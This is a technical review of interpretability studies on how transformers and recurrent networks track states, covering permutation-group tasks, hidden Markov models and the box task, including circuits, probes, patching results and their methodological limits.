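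In the associative models, the strongest attention links form a tree in which later layers connect positions that are further apart. The tree has redundant and crossing branches. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, which would make sense in a model that computes a state at every position.

The parity-associative models for S3 arranged the six states as the corners of a triangular prism. One direction separated odd from even states, and the perpendicular plane held three clusters, each with one odd and one even state. Which states shared a cluster varied between models, so a direction in this plane may represent different information in different models. For one S5 model, Li and colleagues plotted a projection with four clusters. The position of the first object determined the cluster, and two of the five positions shared one.

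### Why a matching pattern is not enough

Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. A model that uses the associative algorithm should produce the associative pattern, but another mechanism could produce it too.

Prefix patching changes only a₁, so the results trace the route of a₁ but don't show what the model combines with it on the way. A model could carry a₁ unchanged from position 1 to positions 2, 4 and 8, multiply everything at the end, and produce the same prefix-patching pattern. The deletion results make this alternative less likely, but they don't show that position 4 holds the product a₁a₂a₃a₄.

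A stricter test would replace the activation at position 4 after layer 2 with one from a sequence whose first four permutations differ from the original's but have the same product. If the model uses the associative algorithm, the answer at position 8 should stay the same. An activation from a sequence with a different product should change the answer to the one the new product implies. Li and colleagues don't report such a test. They also patched the residual stream, not individual components, so their results show more about where the information travels than about the circuit that processes it.

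### What decides between the two algorithms

To see how often each algorithm appears, Li and colleagues classified many models after 10,000 training steps, using accuracy alone instead of repeating the full patching and probing analysis. A parity-associative model still gets the parity right on sequences too long for it to get the exact state right, whereas an associative model starts to fail at both at the same length.

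| Model and earlier training | Algorithm usually learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or not | About half of each |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | Associative |
| Pythia, not pretrained | Parity-associative |
| Either model, first trained on documents of S3 tokens grouped into topics | Associative |
| Either model, first trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |

Model size made little difference to which algorithm models learned. Parity training also switched pretrained Pythia models from the associative algorithm to the parity-associative one. Training on random S3 tokens left the proportions unchanged, so the effect of the topic documents must have come from their statistical structure, not just from extra practice with the tokens. Starting with short sequences had no clear effect either. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned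 the parity-associative one.

Later experiments by Zhang and Li agree with the result for Pythia models that were not pretrained. They trained models with the Pythia-160M architecture at four depths, with eight runs at each depth. In 26 of the 32 runs, the model learned the class of the state before the state. In smaller models trained on S5, parity came first in 92 of 108 runs, and no run looked like the associative algorithm. These counts describe an early stage of training, so some of the models might have changed later.

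The associative models generally converged faster and stayed accurate on longer sequences. The others learned parity for all 100 positions before they began to learn the states. Circuits from two runs may therefore differ because the models learned different algorithms, which is a separate problem from finding several circuits within one model.

### Models that know only a class of states

A parity-associative model may still correctly identify whether the state is odd or even on sequences too long for it to identify the exact state. Zhang and Li found the same kind of partial accuracy with classes other than parity. Their transformer for the even permutations of four objects (A4), described earlier, almost always identified the right class of four states but gave the exact state only 24.98% of the time.

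One class in A4 contains the identity and the three permutations that swap two separate pairs of objects. The eight permutations that rotate three objects make up the other two classes. If the classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, starting with the one that contains the identity, the class of a product is the sum of its elements' classes modulo 3. A model can therefore find the product's class by counting how many elements belong to each class, regardless of their order.

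If the model identifies only the class and the four members are equally likely, it will guess the right member a quarter of the time when the class is right. The class was right 99.96% of the time, so the expected accuracy is 24.99%, almost exactly the observed figure. The model's probabilities within the class also differed from an even split by only 0.0002 bits on average, whereas they would have differed by 2 bits if the model had fully identified the state. Linear probes recovered the class from the activations, but did little better than chance at identifying the member.

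Zhang and Li also proved that counting can't do much better. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the classes contain f states each. The best accuracy that any method can reach at position t without using the order of the inputs is at most

1/f + (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2^(t + 1))

For A4 at position 17, the bound is 25.7%. It falls towards 25% as the sequence gets longer, because different orders of the same elements lead to the four members almost equally often.

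Results from other groups support this explanation. SL(2,3), a group of 24 matrices, also has three classes, but each contains eight states. When models trained on it identified the right class, they gave the exact state about 12.5% of the time, or one in eight. In S4, which has two classes of 12 states, the rate was 8.3%, or about one in 12. In an eight-element group where the order of multiplication never matters, each class contains one state, and the same architecture reached 99.3%.

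Zhang and Li tested this more directly by shuffling the inputs. Across 28 models covering seven groups, the models tracked the exact state for the first few positions, but beyond those, shuffling hardly changed their predictions. Longer training extended this range only modestly. Even after five million updates, a model for S4 was reliable only up to position 9.

Some transformers learned finer classes that do depend on the order of the permutations. One model trained only on the odd permutations of S4 distinguished six classes of four states. Its answer was in the right class 89.3% of the time and exactly right 22.3% of the time, so again about one in four of the answers in the right class were exactly right. Zhang and Li saw intermediate classes of this kind in 5 of 21 runs.

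Researchers therefore need to find out which state a model tracks before looking for its circuit. If a model tracks only the class of a state, patching between states of different classes can find the components that track the class. A researcher who assumes that the model tracks exact states could mistake these components for a circuit that multiplies permutations.

Sequence length also matters, because the A4 models typically tracked the exact state for about four positions and only its class after that. A circuit found on three-element prompts may therefore explain little about how the same model answers at position 50. Measuring accuracy separately for classes and exact states, and shuffling the inputs, can reveal this change before any patching begins.

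### Swapping states in recurrent networks

Zhang and Li also tested whether the network uses a class as a variable. They did this by swapping states in recurrent networks (LSTMs and GRUs) that they trained on A5, not in the transformers above. All six networks they analysed passed through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two particular objects but not of the other three. The two objects can occupy 20 pairs of positions, and each pair leaves three possible even permutations.

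For the swap, they ran two sequences whose states at position 50 belonged to different classes. They replaced the vector stored in one layer of the first network with the corresponding vector from the second sequence, the donor, then continued with the first sequence's remaining 50 inputs. If the vector encodes the class, later predictions should follow the donor's class as those inputs update it.

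Swapping the whole vector changed the prediction to the donor's class between 92% and nearly 100% of the time. Only a few directions were responsible, three in each of four networks and seven in each of the other two. Swapping just these directions worked almost as well as a full swap, while swapping everything else left the original class in place at least 89% of the time. In two networks checked separately, random vectors of the same length gave the donor's class about as often as chance.

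In the two networks with seven directions, the representation had a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. Swapping only one part transferred the donor's class about 16% to 21% of the time, but swapping both transferred it more than 99% of the time. Testing each part separately would have suggested that neither carried the state.

The networks with three directions arranged the 20 classes almost exactly like the corners of a regular dodecahedron. An input permutation moved each class's average vector roughly as a rotation of the dodecahedron would. Individual activations followed these rotations less closely than the class averages did.

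These classes suit a network that processes one input at a time, because it can compute the new positions of objects 1 and 2 from their current positions and the next permutation. An associative algorithm also has to combine separate segments of a sequence, and the classes don't contain enough information for that. For example, the first segment might move the two objects to positions 3 and 5, while the summary of the second gives only where objects that start in positions 1 and 2 end up. Parity doesn't have this problem, because the parities of two segments determine the parity of the whole.

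Zhang and Li surveyed 41 standard transformers and found that each either merged states into classes that can be combined across segments or did not merge states at all. They present this as an observed difference and do not claim that the architecture rules out the other kind of class. A transformer with an added loop that fed its last layer's output back into its first did pass through a stage with that other kind.

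### Patching transformers between matched inputs

A recurrent network keeps all its information about earlier inputs in its stored vectors, but a transformer can attend to every earlier position. So the corresponding experiment in a transformer may have to replace activations at many positions at once.

Zhang and Li did this in models trained on the group of eight rotations and reflections of a square (D4 in their notation, D8 in Shih and colleagues'). The only inputs were a quarter-turn and a reflection, the case mentioned earlier in which three parities determine the state. Linear readouts at the input to the last layer recovered separate running counts of quarter-turns at odd and even positions. To test whether the model uses these counts, Zhang and Li made a donor sequence by changing one token at an odd position and one at an even position. They then copied the donor's residual stream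 into the original run at the earlier odd positions only.

The output moved towards the answer for a sequence in which only the odd-position token was changed. If each position had stored the running product, the copied activations after both changes would have reflected both. This is good evidence that the models counted moves rather than updating a state.

The first replacement changed the answer in 21% to 69% of cases, because the last position also held counts from the original sequence. Also replacing the activation at the last position raised this to between 76% and 100% in eight models, for sequences of 32 and 64 tokens. In a follow-up with 18 criteria fixed in advance, one new model met all of them and another met 14.

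A second set of transformers tracked a state that total counts can't determine. The state is a triple of integers (x, y, z) that starts at zero. Input a adds 1 to x, input b adds 1 to y, and each has an inverse that subtracts 1. Whenever y changes, z also changes:

new z = old z + (current x) × (change in y)

The sequences aab, aba and baa all end with x = 2 and y = 1, but z is 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Three models output the whole triple (x, y, z) correctly about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100.

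To trace the update of z, Zhang and Li built pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the token just before a chosen position was a or its inverse. This changes x by 2 but not y or z. If the next token changes y, z should shift by 2. When they copied the third attention layer's keys and values for the chosen position from the other run, exactly this shift occurred in 83%, 27% and 61% of cases in the three models. The predictions for x and y did not change.

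These keys and values carry much of the needed information, but they may also contain other things. Zhang and Li tried to isolate the update, which is the product of x and the change in y. A linear probe could read it from the second MLP layer. But when they transferred only the component that encoded the update according to their linear fit, the predicted z moved by at most about 0.02% of the expected amount. The update may take another form in the model, or the answer may depend on a different route. Zhang and Li don't claim to have found a complete circuit.

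### Extracting states and transitions

All these experiments test activations for a state that the researchers chose in advance. A more exploratory approach is to group the activations first and then check whether the groups behave like states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) tested this approach on transformers trained to predict sequences from a *hidden Markov model*. At each step, this process emits a token with probabilities that depend on its hidden state, then moves at random to the next state. The transformer receives only the tokens. Unlike the inputs in a word problem, they don't determine the state, so even an ideal observer can only assign probabilities to the possible states.

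The process had four states and six tokens. X made the states easy, moderately hard or very hard to infer by changing how distinctive their tokens were. For example, the first state emitted its most common token 78%, 45% or 24% of the time. Fifteen small two-layer transformers, five for each version, came close to the best possible predictions. X then took the following steps:

1. Record the residual stream at one layer for a set of sequences.
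2. Divide the activations into four clusters, and match each cluster to a hidden state using the known states.
3. On new sequences, assign each activation to a cluster and count how often one cluster follows another.
4. Compare these frequencies with the true transition probabilities.
5. Replace an activation with the centre of a chosen cluster, and check whether the model then predicts the tokens that the corresponding state emits.

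X calls the last step *state forcing*. The table gives the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities in step 4, and from the chosen state's token probabilities in step 5. Lower values are better.

| States | Transitions, trained model | Transitions, untrained model | Transitions, shuffled labels | Tokens, no forcing | Tokens, right cluster | Tokens, wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
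| Easy to infer | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately hard | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Very hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

When the states were easy to infer, clusters from the trained model gave much better transition probabilities than shuffled labels. But clusters from an untrained transformer did nearly as well, so this doesn't show that training created the clusters. A likely reason is that activations reflect the previous token even before training. If that token usually reveals the previous state, labels based on it follow the same transition probabilities as the states, with a one-step delay.

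The moderately hard version gives the best evidence of learning. Its trained models recovered the transitions better than the untrained ones, and forcing the right cluster helped while forcing the wrong one did not. In the very hard version, forcing the wrong cluster helped as much as forcing the right one, so the improvement did not depend on which state X was meant to force.

Cluster centres may be unlike any activation the model normally produces, so X also swapped in activations from other sequences. In the easy version, swapping in an activation from the same cluster changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.009, compared with 0.236 for one from a different cluster. In the very hard version, the changes were only 0.001 and 0.003. The overall pattern held with a second set of transition probabilities, and features from a sparse autoencoder did not improve the results.

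The method examines one location in the residual stream and, despite its name, doesn't identify a circuit of heads or neurons. It requires knowing the number of states and their labels. State forcing also checks only the next token's probabilities, not whether the model then moves from the forced state to the correct next state.

That gap may be hard to close at the location X used. Its label, *resid_post_1*, normally means the output of the second layer, which is the last layer in these models. If it means that here, no layer remains through which the forced activation could affect the states at later positions. Testing an update would require forcing a state at an earlier layer and checking whether the model's later predictions follow the known transition probabilities.

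## Circuits that track objects described in text

A text that describes a situation names objects and places, and a question at the end may concern only one of them, whereas every token of a word problem changes the state. To study how language models handle such texts, researchers often use the *box task*, which Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, may then describe some objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

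Prakash and colleagues found the first circuit for this task in 2024. Their prompts described no changes to the boxes' contents, so the model only had to recall the starting arrangement. A prompt might list the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The key is in Box F, the lamp is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". Each object comes before its box label in the list, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of "Box F contains the" and repeating the next word.

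### Four groups of heads

Llama-7B named the correct object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice among the seven objects. Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts, with counterfactuals that changed the objects, labels and question. The 72 heads that remained after pruning form four groups, which the table lists in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Heads | Position where they act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
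|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, structure readers | 5 | Box label in the description | Their own clause | Unclear |
| C, position detectors | 20 | Box label in the question | The same label in the description | Position of the correct object |
| B, position transmitters | 7 | Last token | Box label in the question | Position of the correct object |
| A, value fetchers | 40 | Last token | The correct object | The object itself |

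These counts include a head once for each position where it acts. Some heads act at more than one position, so the circuit contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024.

The last column comes from patching with counterfactual prompts. Suppose the original prompt asks about the first box, while the counterfactual has other objects and labels and asks about the third. If a head carries the position of the answer, inserting its counterfactual output should make the model name the third object in the original prompt. If it carries the object, the model should name the third object in the counterfactual.

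Prakash and colleagues trained masks to select the heads that produce each effect. All 40 heads in group A carried the object, while 5 of the 7 in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carried its position. The group A heads receive the position through their queries, so it determines where they attend. They then copy the object directly from its own token.

### Faithful but not complete

With all the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit was correct 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position were almost never correct. That is worse than guessing among the seven objects, so the ablation must have broken these circuits altogether.

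The circuit also kept every MLP layer, which gave it a large advantage. Prakash and colleagues kept these layers because they were studying how information moves between tokens, not how the layers transform it. The perfect faithfulness score therefore applies only to the choice of heads and does not show which MLP layers the task needs. This matters more when the model has to combine a state with an update, which may well happen in MLP layers, than when it only has to recall an arrangement.

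The same 72 heads also worked in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They recovered 97% of the accuracy of Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations. Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic, were better at the task, with an accuracy of 82%. The 72 heads reached 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, or 89% and 88% of the full models' accuracy. A new search in each of these two models found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72.

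Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism and added heads to it. Running Goat's larger circuit in the original Llama-7B raised accuracy from the full model's 66% to 77%, so some of the heads outside that circuit probably reduce accuracy.

The completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, gave less favourable results.

| Heads removed | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit |
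|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Group A | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Group B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Group C | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Group D | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Random subsets of the circuit, on average | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Without its 40 value fetchers, the full model still answers 19% of the prompts correctly, while the circuit answers none. Other heads must be able to do part of the same job, either all the time or only as backups. For group C, both accuracies are so close to zero that they could hardly differ, so the small gap is weak evidence that this part of the circuit is complete.

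### What the position signal contains

"Position" could mean a token's place in the text or an object's place in the list. To distinguish these, Prakash and colleagues added material to the counterfactual prompt and patched the position transmitters again. The model named the predicted object 35% of the time with random text at the start, but 25% of the time with an extra object and box there. The signal therefore seems to depend more on the order of the object–box pairs than on token count. But even the most successful variant redirected the answer only 38% of the time, so position in the list cannot be the whole explanation.

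Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described the transfer in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked it what one character believes a container holds.

They propose that the model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second. The model then uses these IDs in what they call a *lookback*. It copies one ID to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits beside the *payload*, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. An attention head at that token turns the pointer into a query, finds the address with the matching key, and fetches the payload.

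The model answers the question using two lookbacks. In the first, it uses the IDs of the character and container to find the matching drink's token and retrieve the drink's own ID. In the second, it uses the drink's ID to find the same token again and retrieve the drink's name.

One experiment separates the two steps. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer is coffee. A counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the answer is tea, which comes first. A researcher then replaces the final token's activation in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run. The model should answer "beer" if that activation carries a pointer to the first drink, and "tea" if it carries the drink's name.

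Replacing the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is the answer to neither prompt. Replacing it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve the drink's name between layers 52 and 56.

The result for "beer" is hard to explain if the patch just carries an answer from one run to the other. But because the story has only two drinks, a patch that made the model avoid "coffee" could have the same effect. The researchers also used only stories that the model answered correctly, and nobody in them refills a container. The experiments therefore show how the model links facts but don't show how it updates them.

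Patching one location at a time can miss a lookback. Some stories include a sentence saying that one character can see the other, which gives the first character more knowledge. Replacing the activations of that sentence changed the answer up to layer 23, and replacing the activations of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, only replacing both sets of activations changed the answer. This makes sense if the pointer and address have to match, because replacing only one leaves them with different IDs.

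### Three ways to find the same item

Longer lists make it possible to separate position from other signals. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts in which three possible signals lead to different answers. For example:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

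Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the counterfactual prompt to the original prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the activation points to the second pair in the list, the model should answer "jam". If it contains the name Ann (the *lexical* mechanism, in their terms), the answer should be "ale". If it points to the word "pie" itself (the *reflexive* mechanism), the answer should be "pie".

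With 20 groups of items, position determined most of Gemma-2-2B's answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% in the middle. Answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted were usually items close to the position in the patch. In the middle of a long list, the position signal therefore seems to identify only an approximate location, and the other two signals help the model select the right item.

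The reflexive signal needed an extra test because a pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" itself have the same effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to an item missing from the original list. At the same layer as before, the model did not output this item, as expected if the signal was a pointer, since the list had no such item to point to. One layer later, the model did output it, so the answer itself had arrived by then.

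They combined the three signals in a formula for the score of item i:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · 1(i = l) + w_R · 1(i = r)

Here p, l and r are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. The function 1(…) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights can also vary along the list.

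The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on average on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An exact position signal alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. These scores compare averages over 150 patches for each combination of p, l and r, so the formula could predict individual answers less well. The same general mixture of signals appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

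The word order in the box task makes the reflexive signal especially relevant. In "The key is in Box F", the label F comes after "key". Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the representation at "key" cannot contain F. A head therefore cannot use F to locate the key and needs a pointer to the object instead. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula, leaving out the reflexive term reduced similarity from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, while leaving out the lexical term had little effect. The 2024 box circuit may therefore pass on such pointers as well as positions.

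### Gathering the contents at the question

These studies all left out the part of the box task that requires state tracking. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restored it in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using prompts with up to 12 operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes one out, and MOVE transfers one between boxes. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and repeated some experiments on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

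A model could update the contents of all seven boxes as it processes the text, or it could collect only the relevant information once it reaches the question. To distinguish these, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token. *Global* probes predicted where each object was, and *local* probes predicted only whether it was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the prompt, CodeLlama's local probes reached nearly 0.9 accuracy (chance is about 0.5), while its global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12).

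Even the small advantage over chance is weak evidence that the last token represents the other boxes' contents. Suppose the objects are spread evenly across seven boxes and the token represents only the contents of the queried box. An ideal probe could then correctly place the one-seventh of objects in that box and guess among the other six boxes for the rest, giving an accuracy of 2/7, or about 0.29.

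The model could have stored the states elsewhere, such as at the box label in each operation. Tang and colleagues trained probes at these labels to read each box's contents up to that point. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the last token, the corresponding figures were 63% and 57%. However, Tang and colleagues trained the box-label probes only on the last layer. The model might hold the contents in a middle layer and no longer need them at that token by the last one.

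Tang and colleagues found that probes could read the box's earlier and final contents at about the same depth. If the model waited for the question and then applied the operations one by one in successive layers, probes for the earlier contents should work best in earlier layers. They concluded that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the question. This differs from the permutation models that combine longer and longer segments from layer to layer.

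### Adding an object

To answer a question after a PUT operation, the model has to name both the described object and the added one. Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace a separate circuit for each. In CodeLlama, both circuits had the same four groups of heads as the 2024 circuit, with 106 heads in the circuit for the described object and 118 in the circuit for the added one.

The overlap between corresponding groups is the number of shared heads divided by the size of the smaller group. Groups A and B, which act at the last token, shared a substantial part of their heads with their counterparts, whereas groups C and D shared few. Gemma-2-2B had a similar pattern.

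Tang and colleagues then swapped groups to see whether different heads perform the same function. For example, they took the circuit for the described object, replaced its group D with group D from the PUT circuit, and ablated all other heads. They checked whether the described object was still one of the model's top two predictions. In CodeLlama, swapping group D worked best, even though the two versions had few heads in common. They take this to mean that both versions bind objects to boxes.

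A high score after a swap could also mean that the circuit depends little on that group. In Llama-7B, removing group D only reduced the circuit's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.46. The fair baseline for a swap is therefore the circuit with group D removed and not replaced.

Another experiment supports a shared mechanism more directly. Tang and colleagues looked for directions in the last token's residual stream that encode an object's position. Directions found using the described object worked equally well for the added one, and vice versa. The two circuits therefore seem to write the position in the same format, though they use partly different heads.

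These circuits explain how each object becomes a candidate for the answer better than they explain how the model lists the full contents of the box. CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the described objects or only the added ones.

### Finding a circuit for an absence

REMOVE is harder to study with patching because the correct result is that the model does not name the removed object. The obvious counterfactuals also have problems. Deleting the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2" shifts all the later tokens, and replacing "jar" with an object that is not in the box creates an impossible instruction.

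A valid pair of prompts is possible if the box contains two objects and each prompt removes a different one. The correct answer is then the object that remains, so patching will also find all the components that retrieve that object in the usual way. Separating these from the components that handle the removal requires further tests.

Tang and colleagues first measured how a REMOVE sentence changes the logits. In CodeLlama, the removed object's logit hardly changed on average, but the logits of the other objects in the prompt rose, so the removed object fell in the ranking. This may be another reason why a circuit is hard to find, since there may be no component that clearly subtracts from the removed object's logit.

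Objects removed from boxes the question did not ask about also rose less than the others. This suggests that the model suppresses a removed object everywhere, not just in the box it came from. Tang and colleagues call this *global removal*.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a circuit by testing whether a REMOVE sentence passes on the position of the removed object. They replaced the activations for parts of the sentence with those from a counterfactual that should have changed which object the model suppressed. Replacing the activations for the whole sentence worked best, but it had the predicted effect only about 15% of the time, so position is probably not the main signal. A circuit could still use other information, and they leave the full mechanism open.

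### The removal tag

They found no circuit, so they used probes to look for a *removal tag*, a signal that marks an object as removed. The probes classified each pairing of 100 objects and seven boxes as absent, present or removed. In CodeLlama, the probes could read this status from both the object and the box label in a REMOVE sentence, most clearly in layers 5 to 10. The box label gave higher accuracy overall.

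To test whether the model uses the tag, Tang and colleagues erased it. At one layer and one token, they removed the component of the activation along the probe's directions, then let the model continue. When they erased the tag at the object's token in an early layer, the model named the removed object again and still named the other objects in the box. Erasing the tag at the box label had no such effect, even when done in many layers.

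The more accurate probe therefore detected information that the model does not seem to use for this purpose. The successful erasure is better evidence. The failed erasure is a partial control because it shows that erasing a probe's directions does not automatically bring the object back.

The tag's location also explains why removal would be global. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the token "jar" comes before the box number, so its activation cannot contain that number. A tag at that token can mark the jar as removed, but cannot specify which box it was removed from. Changing the word order to "From Box 2, remove the jar" could test this explanation.

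For PUT, erasing the signal that an object is present worked best at a different location, the box label, where the model can link the object to its box. MOVE appeared to use both a removal tag on the object and a presence signal at its new box.

### Failures that the tag predicts

In the original box task, each object appears in only one box, so removing it everywhere gives the right result. Tang and colleagues wrote three new tests, with 300 prompts each, in which global removal should fail. The model fails when it leaves out an object that should still be in the box. They tried to repair the failures by erasing the removal tag, and reported results for the single layer where this worked best.

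| Test | CodeLlama-13B: failures | CodeLlama-13B: failures repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Llama-3.1-70B: failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the prompt removes one of them | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The prompt removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

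The explanation predicted failures nobody had tested for, which counts in its favour. But the largest failure rates come from the least clear test. Someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might reasonably assume that the speaker named the wrong box and that the hat is gone. The test with two pills does not have this ambiguity, and the models still failed in 56% and 27% of cases.

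The peach test measures whether the model accounts for the order of operations. Llama-3.1-70B was almost perfect, so it must have some way to override an earlier removal. A tag that suppresses an object regardless of what happens next therefore describes CodeLlama much better than it describes Llama-3.1-70B. The 50% repair rate in this test is weak evidence, because a 1% failure rate is only about three prompts.

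Erasing the tag repaired more than half of the failures in the first two tests but only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the third. Tang and colleagues suggest that this model also has trouble putting the operations in order, which erasing a tag cannot fix.

### Do these models keep a world state?

Tang and colleagues' version of the box task doesn't require a sequential method, although they describe the task as fundamentally sequential. Every operation names its object, and each object is in at most one box, so the latest sentence that mentions an object is enough to determine where it is. A model can check all the objects in parallel, whereas in A5 it has to combine the permutations in order. An instruction such as "Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2" would remove this shortcut, because its effect depends on what is in Box 1 at that point.

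Gathering facts at the question can therefore work well for this task. CodeLlama makes errors because, when it gathers these facts, it partly ignores which box an object left and whether the object came back.

Earlier work seemed to show that language models update the states of objects as they read. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas reported that probes could decode these changing states from the models' activations and that editing the activations changed the output. Tang and colleagues' local probes also decoded the state of the queried box, but only after the question, so their success doesn't show that the model kept the state up to date while reading.

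Models trained on the board game Othello benefit more from tracking the full state, because they have to predict a legal move after every move, and which moves are legal depends on the whole board. A language model reading about seven boxes gets no benefit from tracking all of them until the text indicates which one matters.

The evidence from the box task is also limited to a few models and a difficult way of prompting them. When one operation affected the queried box, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 12.6% of the time. With the same bare prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was correct 28.8% of the time, empty boxes included, but adding an instruction and two worked examples raised this to 91.3%. Tang and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the bare prompt. They usually selected cases where the model's answer, or at least its first word, was correct, but these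 cases may not represent how Llama works when it does the task reliably.

Worked examples may change the mechanism. Without them, CodeLlama suppressed a removed object more strongly when its box was close to the queried box. This pattern largely disappeared after two examples, but it remained in Gemma-2-9B. None of these experiments let the model write down the contents after each operation, so they don't show what happens with a scratchpad.

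### Patching state transitions in smaller models

Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, also found signs of lookup. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts describing three boxes, three objects and two moves, then asked where one object was. In each of 100 counterfactuals, they changed either the object's starting box or its last move to change the correct answer.

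Restoring the clean residual stream in early layers, either at the object's last mention or at the box it moved to, brought back the clean answer. The effect began to fade around layers 20 to 40 of the model's 48, which suggests the information had moved to later tokens by then. The attention heads with the largest effects were in later layers. In an example about a watch, the five strongest heads attended from the last token mainly to the label of the box in the watch's last move.

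This is what we would expect if GPT-2 XL finds the latest relevant sentence and copies the destination from it. The attention pattern alone doesn't prove that it does, and Li and colleagues did not use path patching to trace how the heads find the right sentence. But the result gives no reason to think GPT-2 XL works out the position after each move.

The other experiments used random automata. A prompt might show action M leading from state a to state b and action K leading back to a, and the model must then predict where M leads next. Since the prompt includes the current state, the model only has to infer one transition from earlier examples. It could do this by finding an earlier place where the same action followed the same state.

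Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1B on prompts in which the same action has different results from two states, then changed one of the states. Patching suggested that information about the changed state did not reliably reach the last token, and that information about the action did not reach it either. They concluded that the models were most likely matching patterns.

The counterfactual prompt makes this conclusion less certain. Changing the state produced a prompt in which the same action led from the same state to two different results, so the prompt no longer described a consistent automaton and had no single correct answer. A cleaner test would change the current state to another one whose transition the prompt has already shown, so that the original and altered prompts each have one correct answer.
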